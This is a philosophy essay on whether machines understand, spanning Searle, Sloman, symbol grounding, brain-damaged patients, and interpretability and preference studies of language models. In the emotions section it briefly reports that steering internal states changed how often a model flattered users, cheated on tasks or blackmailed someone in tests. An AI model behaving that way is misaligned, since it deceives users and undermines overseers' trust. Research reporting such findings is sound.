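| Tell true statements from false ones by examining the world | Yes, for its own internal states |
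| Find and correct errors in what it has stored | Some vision and planning programs do something like this |
| Use one symbol to ask, instruct or assert | AI planning systems show how, in simple cases |
| Draw inferences | Yes, in a restricted and mostly uncreative way |
| Extend its language | Many languages can be extended, but forming deep new concepts is some way off |
| Represent goals, plans and possibilities | Simple versions exist in planning systems |

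An instruction has the most basic kind of meaning on this list. A computer might receive a code for "copy" followed by two addresses in its memory. If we change the first address, it copies from somewhere else. Sloman held that, roughly, a symbol denotes an action to a computer by making the computer perform it. This doesn't depend on how people read the symbol, so he thought that even a simple computer, unlike a filing cabinet, attaches a primitive sort of meaning to its symbols.

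The vending machine arguably does the same with B7, since the letter selects the row and the number selects the column. Sloman could accept this and add that the machine meets very few of his other conditions. He saw no clear boundary between things that understand and things that don't. "Understanding" refers to a cluster of capacities, and different people, animals and machines may have different subsets of them. He thought that asking which capacities are necessary for real understanding treats an ordinary word as more precise than it is.

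He still thought existing computers lacked a major part of human understanding, because what we understand matters to us. Information could matter to a machine only if the machine had its own desires and preferences. A machine without them might understand well enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but nobody should trust it to run a large company or look after children.

This weakens the 1980 condition, under which a process with no opportunity to interact with motives could not be understanding at all. The slavish servant has no motives of its own, yet it understands to some extent. Sloman and Croucher had considered applying mental words to anything with the right structure to form part of a mind, as if we called an object a screwdriver because of its shape although nobody had ever used it as one. They said that their case against Searle didn't need this broader usage, but Sloman's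 later view goes some way towards adopting it. The 1980 condition still describes full human understanding, and it gives a reason why two systems that process the same sentence in the same way may differ in how much they understand.

Searle might complain that Sloman has changed the subject, because Searle asked whether anything in the room knows what a hamburger is, and Sloman answers with how many conditions on a list the room satisfies. The complaint is partly fair. "Heap" has no sharp boundary either, but one grain of sand is not a heap. Sloman needs a reason to think that the simple computer is more like a small heap than a single grain, and the list alone doesn't give one.

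### What makes a symbol mean "true"

One entry in the table gives motives a less obvious role. Computers use 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", but we could swap the two meanings throughout and every operation would still be correct, just as the same circuit is an AND gate under one convention and an OR gate under the other. Sloman asked what could make 1 mean "true" for the machine itself.

Sloman thought the deepest answer lay in the connection between beliefs and desires. True beliefs are generally the ones that allow plans to succeed. The woman at the party is more likely to get home if she relies on the right timetable than on last year's. Sloman admitted that the connection between truth and success is loose, because a true belief combined with a false one can lead to disaster. He also described a machine that checks its stored statements and rejects those that fail. In that machine, "true"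 would correspond to passing the checks, whether or not the machine wanted anything. So motives can help give symbols their meaning, but his account doesn't require them.

### Contact with the world

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad asked how the meanings of symbols could belong to a system itself instead of depending on the meanings in our heads. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols that need defining. An adult might just manage it by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning a first language, whose position is closer to that of a machine that has only symbols.

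His solution starts with the senses. When we see a horse, we form what he called an iconic representation, an internal copy of the shape it casts on the retina. We can tell one horse from another by comparing these copies. To recognise something as a horse, we need a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things we might confuse with them. People learn most of these features from experience, though some may be innate. The word "horse" can then name the category. Someone who has also learned "stripes" in this way can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra she sees.

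Harnad denied that engineers could build the symbol system first and plug in a camera afterwards. He thought that picking out the things the symbols refer to was nearly the whole problem of cognition.

In *Getting meaning off the ground*, Sloman (2002) called this a revival of concept empiricism, the theory that all simple concepts come from experience of their instances. Following Kant, he objected that having experiences already requires some concepts. Deer can see and run with the herd soon after birth, so evolution must have supplied some of their concepts. The deer are only a minor problem for Harnad, since he allowed for innate representations. Words like "not" and scientific terms for unobservable things are harder for him to explain, because there is nothing to form an icon of.

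Sloman proposed that concepts get much of their meaning from their relations to one another, and that the senses reduce the uncertainty that remains. He called this tethering. For example, someone could learn from books that left and right are opposites, that most people write with the right hand, and that the heart is usually slightly to the left. If she had the two directions reversed, everything she had read would still be consistent. Seeing somebody point to the left would correct her mistake, but most of what she knew about left and right would still have come from books.

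Sloman imagined one machine with cameras, arms and a text terminal, and another with only the terminal and nearly all of the same program. He thought the second machine's limited causal link to the world was enough for it to think about the same world as the first, as a blind and paralysed person can through conversation, or as palaeontologists can think about extinct animals. Without any causal link, he thought, a machine could think about a possible world similar to ours but not about the Tower of London.

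Sloman and Croucher had made the same distinction in 1980. They saw no reason to deny that a person who was totally paralysed, deaf and blind could have thoughts, hopes and fears. But if she had never interacted with the world, she couldn't think about Paris or even her own body, only about similar things in an imaginary world.

That concession is a problem for their computational claim. Smythe observed in his comment that a user can connect a program to any environment without altering its computations. If thoughts about Paris require a causal link to Paris, a program's formal specification is not enough to produce them. Sloman and Croucher could reply that the specification produces a mind and the surroundings determine which things that mind thinks about. This position is reasonable, but weaker than the claim that everything needed for intentionality is computational.

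Grounding doesn't answer Searle either, since he had already imagined himself inside a robot with a camera and still understanding nothing. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, Harnad (1993) still held that his own thoughts had meanings that didn't depend on anyone's interpretation, but he also wrote that grounding "does not equal meaning" and solves no philosophical problems.

### Whether meaning causes anything

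Even if a machine's symbols refer to things in the world, what they refer to might make no difference to what the machine does. The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued this in a 1983 panel with Sloman, *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols*. In his example, a robot's sensors detect an approaching car and produce the expression CAR-COMING. The robot derives an instruction to jump from this expression, and its motors carry it out.

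We can interpret the robot's expression as meaning that a car is coming, because then its sensors usually produce truths, its inferences usually lead from truths to truths, and its motors do what the instructions specify. None of this holds if we interpret the expression as "rice pudding present". The robot does not use our interpretation, however, and McDermott concluded that it explains how the robot works without affecting what the robot does.

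In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a soprano's high note shatters a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing plays no part in breaking it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that learning can give meaning a causal role.

A young jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. Whenever the jay sees a monarch's orange and black wings, its brain goes into a certain state. Before the meal, this state indicated that a monarch was present but didn't stop the jay from eating it. Afterwards, the state makes the jay turn away. Learning connected the state to that movement because the state indicated monarchs. Dretske distinguished the movement's triggering cause, which is the sight of the wings, from its structuring cause, which is whatever set up the brain so that this sight produces this movement. On his account, the state's meaning is part of the structuring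 cause. An engineer made the corresponding connection in McDermott's robot, so the meaning of CAR-COMING explains what she did rather than anything the robot has learned.

If Dretske is right, a history of learning is essential. Oddly, this means that if scientists built an exact copy of the first jay, it would turn away from monarchs in the same way, but the state of its brain wouldn't yet have the meaning that the original's has, because the copy never learned to avoid them.

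Sloman took the opposite view in 2002. He wrote that a mechanism's origin is irrelevant to describing what it does now, and that a similar system assembled all at once, even at random, would support the same states. This is hard to reconcile with the 1980 requirement that a system's motives grow out of long experience. The later view seems better for motives, because a copy of a hungry jay would surely be hungry. History matters more to what a thought is about. Two photographs may be exactly alike, and only their histories make one a picture of a woman and the other a picture of her twin.

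Dretske's account also gives meaning a smaller role than some people want. Meaning explains why the jay's brain is now arranged as it is, but the arrangement alone then produces the bird's behavior. The copy shows this, since it has the same arrangement without the history. So learning may be necessary for some kinds of meaning, but an organism can have the control over behavior that learning usually provides without having learned anything.

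### Patients who cannot move or speak

People with brain damage offer a way to test some of these requirements. In locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, patients are awake but can move little except their eyes. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the syndrome, plainly understood language, since he dictated his memoir *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) by blinking his left eye as an assistant recited the alphabet.

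Some patients can't even blink on request. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported scanning the brains of 54 patients whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative or minimally conscious. They asked the patients to imagine playing tennis at some times and finding their way around a familiar place at others. In healthy people these tasks activate different parts of the brain. Five patients produced the appropriate activity when asked. One of them then used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions and got five out of six right, although the staff had found no way to communicate with him at the bedside.

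The answers show that he understood the questions, although he couldn't act on the outside world in any ordinary way. Sloman and Croucher were therefore right that understanding doesn't require bodily control. But all these patients had once moved about like everyone else, and those who answered questions could still hear and had to decide to cooperate. Their cases don't show that a person could learn what "tennis" means without ever having perceived or done anything. We can conclude much less from the 49 patients who didn't respond, because they might not have heard the request or might have fallen asleep.

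### Language cut off from the rest of the mind

Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can reason without being able to use grammar. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three patients who had trouble telling "The lion killed the man" from "The man killed the lion" but could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered, and work out sums with brackets. This separates reasoning from language, but it doesn't show what someone needs to understand a sentence. For that we would want a patient whose language had survived but had lost its connections to everything else.

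In 1968, Norman Geschwind and colleagues described a woman who came close to this. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged much of her brain but largely spared the language areas, leaving them isolated from the rest of the cortex. She repeated what people said, completed familiar rhymes and learned new songs, but never showed any sign of understanding a word. Sloman and Croucher would have expected something like this, although one patient with such extensive damage can't prove them right. Repeating a sentence may also require much less than working out its grammar and meaning, so we don't know how much of the normal process she still carried out.

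Studies of healthy people suggest something similar. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) distinguish shallow from deep understanding. A network of areas on the left side of the brain responds to language but not to arithmetic, music or reasoning. The researchers think this network supplies only shallow understanding, based on how people use words together. They think deep understanding also requires "exportation", in which the network passes information to other regions that build models of the minds, objects and places the words describe.

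One reason to think the language network works only at a shallow level is that it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. It apparently doesn't check sentences against knowledge of the world. People sometimes don't either. For example, "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until we ask what it could mean.

The evidence for exportation is clearest in the case of other people's thoughts. In experiments by Rebecca Saxe and others, volunteers read short passages in a brain scanner. Some required them to infer what a character believed, while others required a similar inference about a physical representation. An area towards the back of the right side of the brain responded strongly only to the passages about beliefs, even when the volunteers had no question to answer. It also responds to silent films about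 what people are thinking, so it isn't part of the language network.

The evidence is thinner for other kinds of content. Casto and colleagues say it isn't known whether the brain's face area becomes active when people read a description of a face, and some studies have found no exportation at all. Scans also can't show that the additional activity is necessary for understanding, because it might only accompany it. There is no agreed way to measure how deeply someone has understood a sentence. Part of the hypothesis is true almost by definition, since deep understanding is supposed to involve building a model of the situation. Experiments can test the remaining claim that the language network doesn't build the model by itself.

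This supports part of the integration condition. The evidence is strongest for links between language and knowledge of the world, especially knowledge of other minds. There is much less evidence about motives and decisions.

### When nothing matters

Casto and colleagues expect motives to influence how deeply people process what they hear. Someone listening to a doctor describe the treatments for an illness will probably take in more if they have just been diagnosed with it. This makes interest helpful for understanding but not necessary.

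A more extreme case is akinetic mutism, in which patients lie awake and hardly move or speak, although they aren't paralysed. In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who had fallen into this state after a stroke. When she recovered about a month later, she said she had been able to follow what people were saying to her, but had not replied because she had nothing to say and felt no will to answer.

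If her memory was accurate, she understood conversations at a time when they led to no plans and hardly any feelings. We have only her word for this, since nobody could test her comprehension while she was silent. The condition also requires only the opportunity to interact with motives, and she may have kept hers in some dormant form. Still, her case is a problem for the view that a sentence must matter to its hearer at the time. It leaves open whether a person who had never wanted anything could have learned a language, and no other patient can settle that question, because every patient who has lost the will to act once had it.

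Beliefs and inferences are different, because it is hard to imagine understanding without them. Suppose we tell a patient that the cat is in the kitchen, then ask her which room is empty, or where she would take a saucer of milk. If she could draw no conclusions at all, we would say she hadn't understood. We don't need an experiment to establish this, because drawing some of the right conclusions is part of what we mean by understanding a sentence.

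## Whether present AI systems meet the condition

In 1980 Sloman and Croucher wrote that no existing story-understanding program was linked to a suitable larger system of beliefs and decisions. They concluded that, in the ordinary sense of the words, no AI program understood, believed, learned, perceived or even solved problems.

Most of the systems that people now credit with understanding rely on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They then train it further to reply as a helpful assistant. On its own, a model takes in text, and often images, and produces text one token at a time. An agent is a program that runs a model repeatedly, keeps notes for it and lets it use tools such as a calendar or a search engine. A robot can use a model to decide how to move.

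Good answers alone are weak evidence of integration. Experiments that change a system's internal state and measure the effects, such as interchange interventions, are more informative.

### One fact with many uses

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states in Claude, Anthropic's family of models, that can each be used for many purposes. For example, a tourist who learns that the next stop is in France can use that fact to work out which language to try, which currency she needs and what she might have for lunch. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether models have experiences.

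At every layer, a model has a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in this list would affect the model's chances of producing each possible word, either next or later on. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to find what a state generally disposes the model to say, not just what it is about to say in one text. This gave them a direction in the space of activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. They called the method the Jacobian lens because a table of such effects is called a Jacobian in mathematics.

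One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried 50 questions of this type, each with a randomly chosen replacement for the unstated step. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

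Perhaps the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, at various depths in the network. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, so the model apparently uses the animal before it finds the number.

They also tried the same swap in different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They repeated this with months, animals and numbers, using sixteen types of question in total. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries gave the best results and numbers the worst. Most failures came where the lens had hardly detected the original concept, so either the model stores such concepts in some other form or it handles them separately for each task.

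Another experiment shows that a model can have information without making it generally available. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, so it must still have had information about the language in a form that the swap didn't affect.

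The researchers then removed the ten strongest of these word directions at each token, across many layers. The model could still judge whether a sentence was positive or negative and find an answer in a passage, but its score on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. This resembles the distinction Casto and colleagues draw between shallow and deep understanding in people, although here the part that matters for deeper processing is inside the language model.

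These experiments show that some of a model's internal states take part in many different inferences, as beliefs do, but not that the states are beliefs. The lens produces a list of words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show how the model connects them. Such a list couldn't distinguish the belief that a dog bit a man from the belief that a man bit a dog, because both involve the same three concepts.

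The work has had some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the Anthropic team added findings partly in response to Dehaene and Naccache's questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download, and concludes that the results are no evidence either way about experience.

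### Knowledge that fails in use

A student who can define a sonnet but counts any short poem as one hasn't fully understood the definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) documents similar failures, in which models explain a concept correctly and then misapply it. In one example, a model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme.

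The research mainly challenged the use of exam questions to test models. An exam can rely on a few questions because people who answer them correctly can usually apply the concept elsewhere. If a model's mistakes follow a different pattern from people's, we learn much less about the model from the same exam. The failures suggest that a model's knowledge of a definition may not guide its use of the word, although under the integration condition the two should work together.

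The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on models from 2026. *TempoBench* (2025) found a related gap in the leading models of its time between following a system step by step and identifying which conditions caused a result. Every leading model got at least 75 per cent of the steps right, but at best 66.1 per cent of the conditions a model listed were real causes. By far the most common mistake was to include conditions that were not causes. For example, if an alarm rings because someone opened a window while it was armed, a model might also list the hall light as a cause.

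A model can carry out an inference and still be poor at identifying what mattered in it. Similarly, many people can recite the rule for multiplying probabilities but still misjudge a bet. The model's failures show that its links are patchy, but the condition requires only that a sentence can interact with beliefs and inferences, not that it always does so correctly.

### Preferences that predict choices

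Sloman and Croucher found motives the hardest part of the larger system to specify. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer. They repeated questions and reversed the order of the options, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

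They then gave every outcome an average value, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model chooses x over y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ uses the normal curve to turn the number in brackets into a probability. For example, if the averages for x and y are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the number in brackets is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

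The values would predict choices poorly if a model preferred parrots to cats, cats to dogs and dogs to parrots. Random choices produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, but the largest models' choices did so in under 1 per cent. The models also answered open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their own highest value more than 60 per cent of the time.

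These preferences are motives only if they affect what the system does, and consistency alone doesn't show that. A restaurant's price list, for example, ranks dishes consistently but has no motives. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious tasks and preferred those whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to write freely. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models, and the training objectives didn't explain many of them.

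A model that chooses a task is still choosing between options that someone else has set out. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They first measured the preferences of seven models, and these measurements correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then gave the models four kinds of writing task, including essays and translations, and told them that a competition's sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without being told which outcome was attached to each.

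| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome with a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 50% |
| An instruction to make a great effort with none | 76.8% | 50% |
| "You are world-class" with "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 50% |
| A harmful outcome with no stated outcome | 40.5% | 50% |

The second row rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't detect an improvement. The last row shows that the models didn't ignore consequences altogether, since they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, though developers had probably trained models to oppose the causes the researchers chose. The preferences the models showed in the choice test did not detectably make them work harder.

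Someone who thinks models have preferences could reply that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. The study also left out the largest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Preferences that researchers had inferred from standard tests didn't consistently account for the models' choices in strategic situations, where the best choice depends on what others do.

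In people, wanting something usually affects several kinds of behaviour. A man who wants to save a park will vote to save it, and he will also write a better letter about it than about a car park he doesn't care for. The models have something that controls their choices between options, but so far there is little evidence that it affects the rest of their behaviour.

### Emotions and unspoken objections

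Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its behaviour somewhat as fear or anger influences a person's. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted what the emotions had in common, which left one direction in activation space for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "proud".

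They then gave the model 64 activities to compare in pairs, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly. They used the model's choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" direction tended to score low.

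That might be only a correlation, so the researchers added an emotion direction to the activations while the model read some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, this means that if the model had chosen an activity half the time before, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added. The same directions also affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or blackmailed someone in tests.

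The researchers call these states functional emotions and say they don't imply that the model feels anything. They also don't last as human emotions do. A man who has escaped from a dog stays tense for some time afterward, but the researchers found no emotional state that persisted in Sonnet 4.5's activations. The directions follow the emotion relevant to the current text, although the model can recover earlier emotions by looking back at the conversation.

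A model's decisions also depend on its internal states. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a series of choices between A and B, told it that the last choice had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. The lens showed words like "repeat" when the model had been told "happy" and "switch" when it had been told "sad". When the researchers swapped these states, the model's choices reversed.

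In another experiment, the lens detected a preference that did not affect what the model did. The researchers found out which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other one. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens. Yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and it never switched to the one it preferred. When the researchers started its answer with a factual mistake or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, it argued for the mistake only 3 per cent of the time.

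A person with a conviction would usually object aloud if someone attributed the opposite answer to her. Sonnet 4.5 corrects false statements much as a person would, but its preferences have a weaker influence on what it says. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's results, though the experiment tested only one model in an unusual situation.

### Learning that stops

Training adjusts a model many times in response to feedback and shapes its knowledge, skills and preferences, so a model arguably has the kind of history that Sloman and Croucher required. Gurnee and colleagues found traces of this history when they compared a model before and after developers trained it as an assistant. In one prompt, a user says that they took 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that all the pain is gone. While the assistant-trained model was still reading the user's message, the lens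 showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". At the same point in the earlier version, the lens showed words such as "pain" and "feels".

Developers normally fix a model's internal settings before people use it, so a conversation leaves the model unchanged once it ends. During the conversation, the model can use anything in it, and can retrieve it more exactly than human working memory would allow. Developers can train the model again on new facts, though what it learns this way may not connect with much else. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements that a certain person had composed a certain piece. The models then couldn't say who had composed the piece, although they could do so easily when the statement was in the prompt. The experiment used GPT-3 and Llama 1, which are now very old, so newer models may do better.

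The ability to retain new information matters less for understanding a single sentence than Sloman and Croucher's wording suggests. After surgeons removed parts of his brain in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, but he still understood conversations. However, he had acquired his beliefs and wishes in the ordinary way before the operation, and he could still learn some skills with practice, whereas a model retains no new facts or skills once its training is finished.

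### Agents and robots

An agent's program can store information that the model would otherwise lose. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by a language model with a written record of everything the character had observed. When a character had to act, the program selected the entries that were recent, important and relevant to the situation, and gave them to the model. From time to time the model also drew general conclusions from the entries, which were added to the record. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two days the characters passed on invitations, and several came to the party at the right time.

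The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like these have beliefs and desires. On most leading theories, beliefs and desires are states that combine to produce plans and actions. Isabella decorates the café because she has a record that the party is on the 14th and a goal of holding it. If a programmer changed the date in her records, she would decorate on a different day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it less clear whether a language model alone has beliefs and desires, because it lacks a store of records and goals that guides what it does over time.

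Someone could object that the desires on Isabella's list are only sentences that the model reads, and that a secretary can follow her employer's list without wanting anything on it. But the secretary has wishes of her own, and we can tell them apart from her employer's because they sometimes make her act differently. If nothing in Isabella ever conflicted with her list, the comparison would give no reason to say that the desires on it were someone else's. It also wouldn't show that they were hers, so the disagreement is about whether guiding her actions in this way is enough to make them hers.

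Robots connect AI models more closely with the world. In 2023 Google DeepMind demonstrated RT-2, a model trained on text, images and records of robot movements, which produced commands for a robot arm the way other models produce words. Asked to pick up the extinct animal from a table of toys, it chose the dinosaur. The model combined knowledge from text with what the camera showed to move the arm, without a programmed rule connecting extinction with that toy.

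| Part of the larger system | Language model alone | Agent with tools and memory | Robot run by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | What it learned in training and what the current text contains | Also written notes that last between tasks | Also information about its surroundings |
| Perception | Whatever a user supplies | It can look for information and check it | Cameras and other sensors keep supplying information |
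| Motives | Trained preferences and the user's request | Also a goal that lasts between tasks | Usually a task from a user, unless engineers add others |
| Decisions | What to write | Which tools to use and in what order | Which movements to make |
| Lasting learning | None after training | New notes, but no new settings | The same, unless engineers keep training it |

Memory and a standing goal bring the agent closer to meeting the condition than a body brings the robot. A robot that forgets each task when it finishes has perception and control, but what it perceives during one task cannot change its plans for later ones. This fits Sloman and Croucher's view of the robot reply.

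### The burning house

Suppose someone sends a language model Sloman and Croucher's message in Chinese, saying that its house is on fire. The model would probably answer in Chinese that it has no house, and advise the sender to get everyone out and call the fire brigade. So it does more than pick a suitable reply from a rule book, because it combines the message with what it has learned about fires and about itself. But it has no plans to change because of the fire, and it won't wonder later whether everyone got out, because after answering it does nothing until the next message arrives.

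Suppose a woman going abroad gives an agent the standing goal of looking after her house. It can read her messages, look through a camera in the kitchen, make phone calls and keep notes. While it is arranging a plumber's visit, a neighbour writes in Chinese that smoke is coming from the kitchen. The agent stops arranging the visit, looks through the camera, calls the fire brigade and tells the owner. It then makes a note to arrange the visit later.

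Unlike Searle's man with a single added rule to run home, a capable agent could cope if the message were a year old or the house had a new owner. It could notice the date on the message and go back to the plumber. If its notes recorded that the woman had sold the house that morning, it could still call the fire brigade and then warn the new owner. The news would interact with its records, goal, observations and decisions, as the integration condition requires. Engineers would have to test how reliably a particular agent does this.

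The agent still lacks several things that the woman has. If she changed one line of its instructions, it would look after a warehouse instead and disregard the house. Some of its motives are harder to change, since its training might lead it to report a fire even if she had asked it only to water the plants. But it can't outgrow those motives or acquire others through what happens to it. After the fire, the woman might be afraid of leaving the cooker on, and check it for years without having to remind herself why. The agent would have a note about the fire, which would influence it only when its program included the note in the model's input.

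The fire also wouldn't disturb the agent the way it would disturb her. The agent's model might have a state resembling fear while reading the neighbour's message, and that state might affect the next decision. Even so, the agent would probably translate a menu as well as ever if that were its next task. Sloman and Croucher don't say that understanding requires such disturbances, but the difference bears on Sloman's later point that what people understand matters to them.

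### Whether there is only a character

Many researchers describe a language model as something that plays characters. In this view, when a model writes "I would prefer to help", it produces what a helpful assistant would say, and the preference belongs to that assistant only in the sense that Hamlet's preferences belong to Hamlet. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued for this description in 2023, using the game of twenty questions. In the game, a model writes that it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If its final answer is generated several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, whereas a person who had chosen an object would name the same one.

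Sofroniew and colleagues likewise compare the model to a novelist and its assistant to a character in the novel. They found that the model uses the same kind of emotional states for people in stories as for the assistant. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also supports this view. The researchers found a simple formula that predicts from a model's activations which tasks it will choose as an assistant. The same formula also helped to predict its choices when it played other characters. The model seems to use a general mechanism to represent the preferences of whichever character it is writing.

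Developers may nevertheless have given the assistant a special place among the characters the model plays. Gurnee and colleagues examined Sonnet 4.5 as it played characters such as a cynic, a demon and a poet. At the start of these replies, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer", which almost never appeared there when the model answered as Claude. Neither word ranked highly in the version without assistant training. So the trained model distinguishes between its usual role and others, though this distinction might be only another thing it has learned to represent.

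Whether the assistant is a character matters less to the integration condition than it seems. When an actor playing an angry man raises his fist, his own wish not to hurt anyone keeps him from hitting anyone. When an AI agent plays a character that wants to send an email, the agent sends it. Unless something beneath the character has other motives that could stop it, the character's motives control the system. Supporters of the role-play view can answer that this control is unstable, because a different prompt could produce a character with opposite wishes. Sloman and Croucher would also count that against the agent, since they wanted motives that develop over time rather than motives that new instructions can replace.

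### What Searle could say

Searle can apply his argument to a language model without changing it. A model running on ordinary chips performs calculations that a Turing machine could carry out, and so could a man with enough paper and time. He could multiply the numbers for the prompt about webs and write down 8. If someone swapped two of the numbers, as Gurnee and colleagues did, he would write down 6. He could do both without knowing that the question was about spiders. He could also receive an agent's notes or a robot's camera images as numbers, and he wouldn't need to know what they represented.

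Searle could accept every result about language models and still maintain that none of them concerns understanding. Gurnee and colleagues say that their findings have no bearing on theories that tie consciousness to the brain's biology or its physical causal structure. The experiments answer a question about control by showing that particular states inside a model affect its answers, choices and plans. Searle had already allowed that a machine might have such control without a mind.

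The results still count against using the original room as a model of these systems, because the Chinese symbols in that room affect nothing else. In a language model, a state that stands for France can affect what the model writes about languages, capitals and continents, and a message can change an agent's plan. To deny that these systems understand anything, Searle would need the version of his story in which the man carries out all the computations of a mind. That version works only if what the man says about his own understanding is true of everything that happens inside him.
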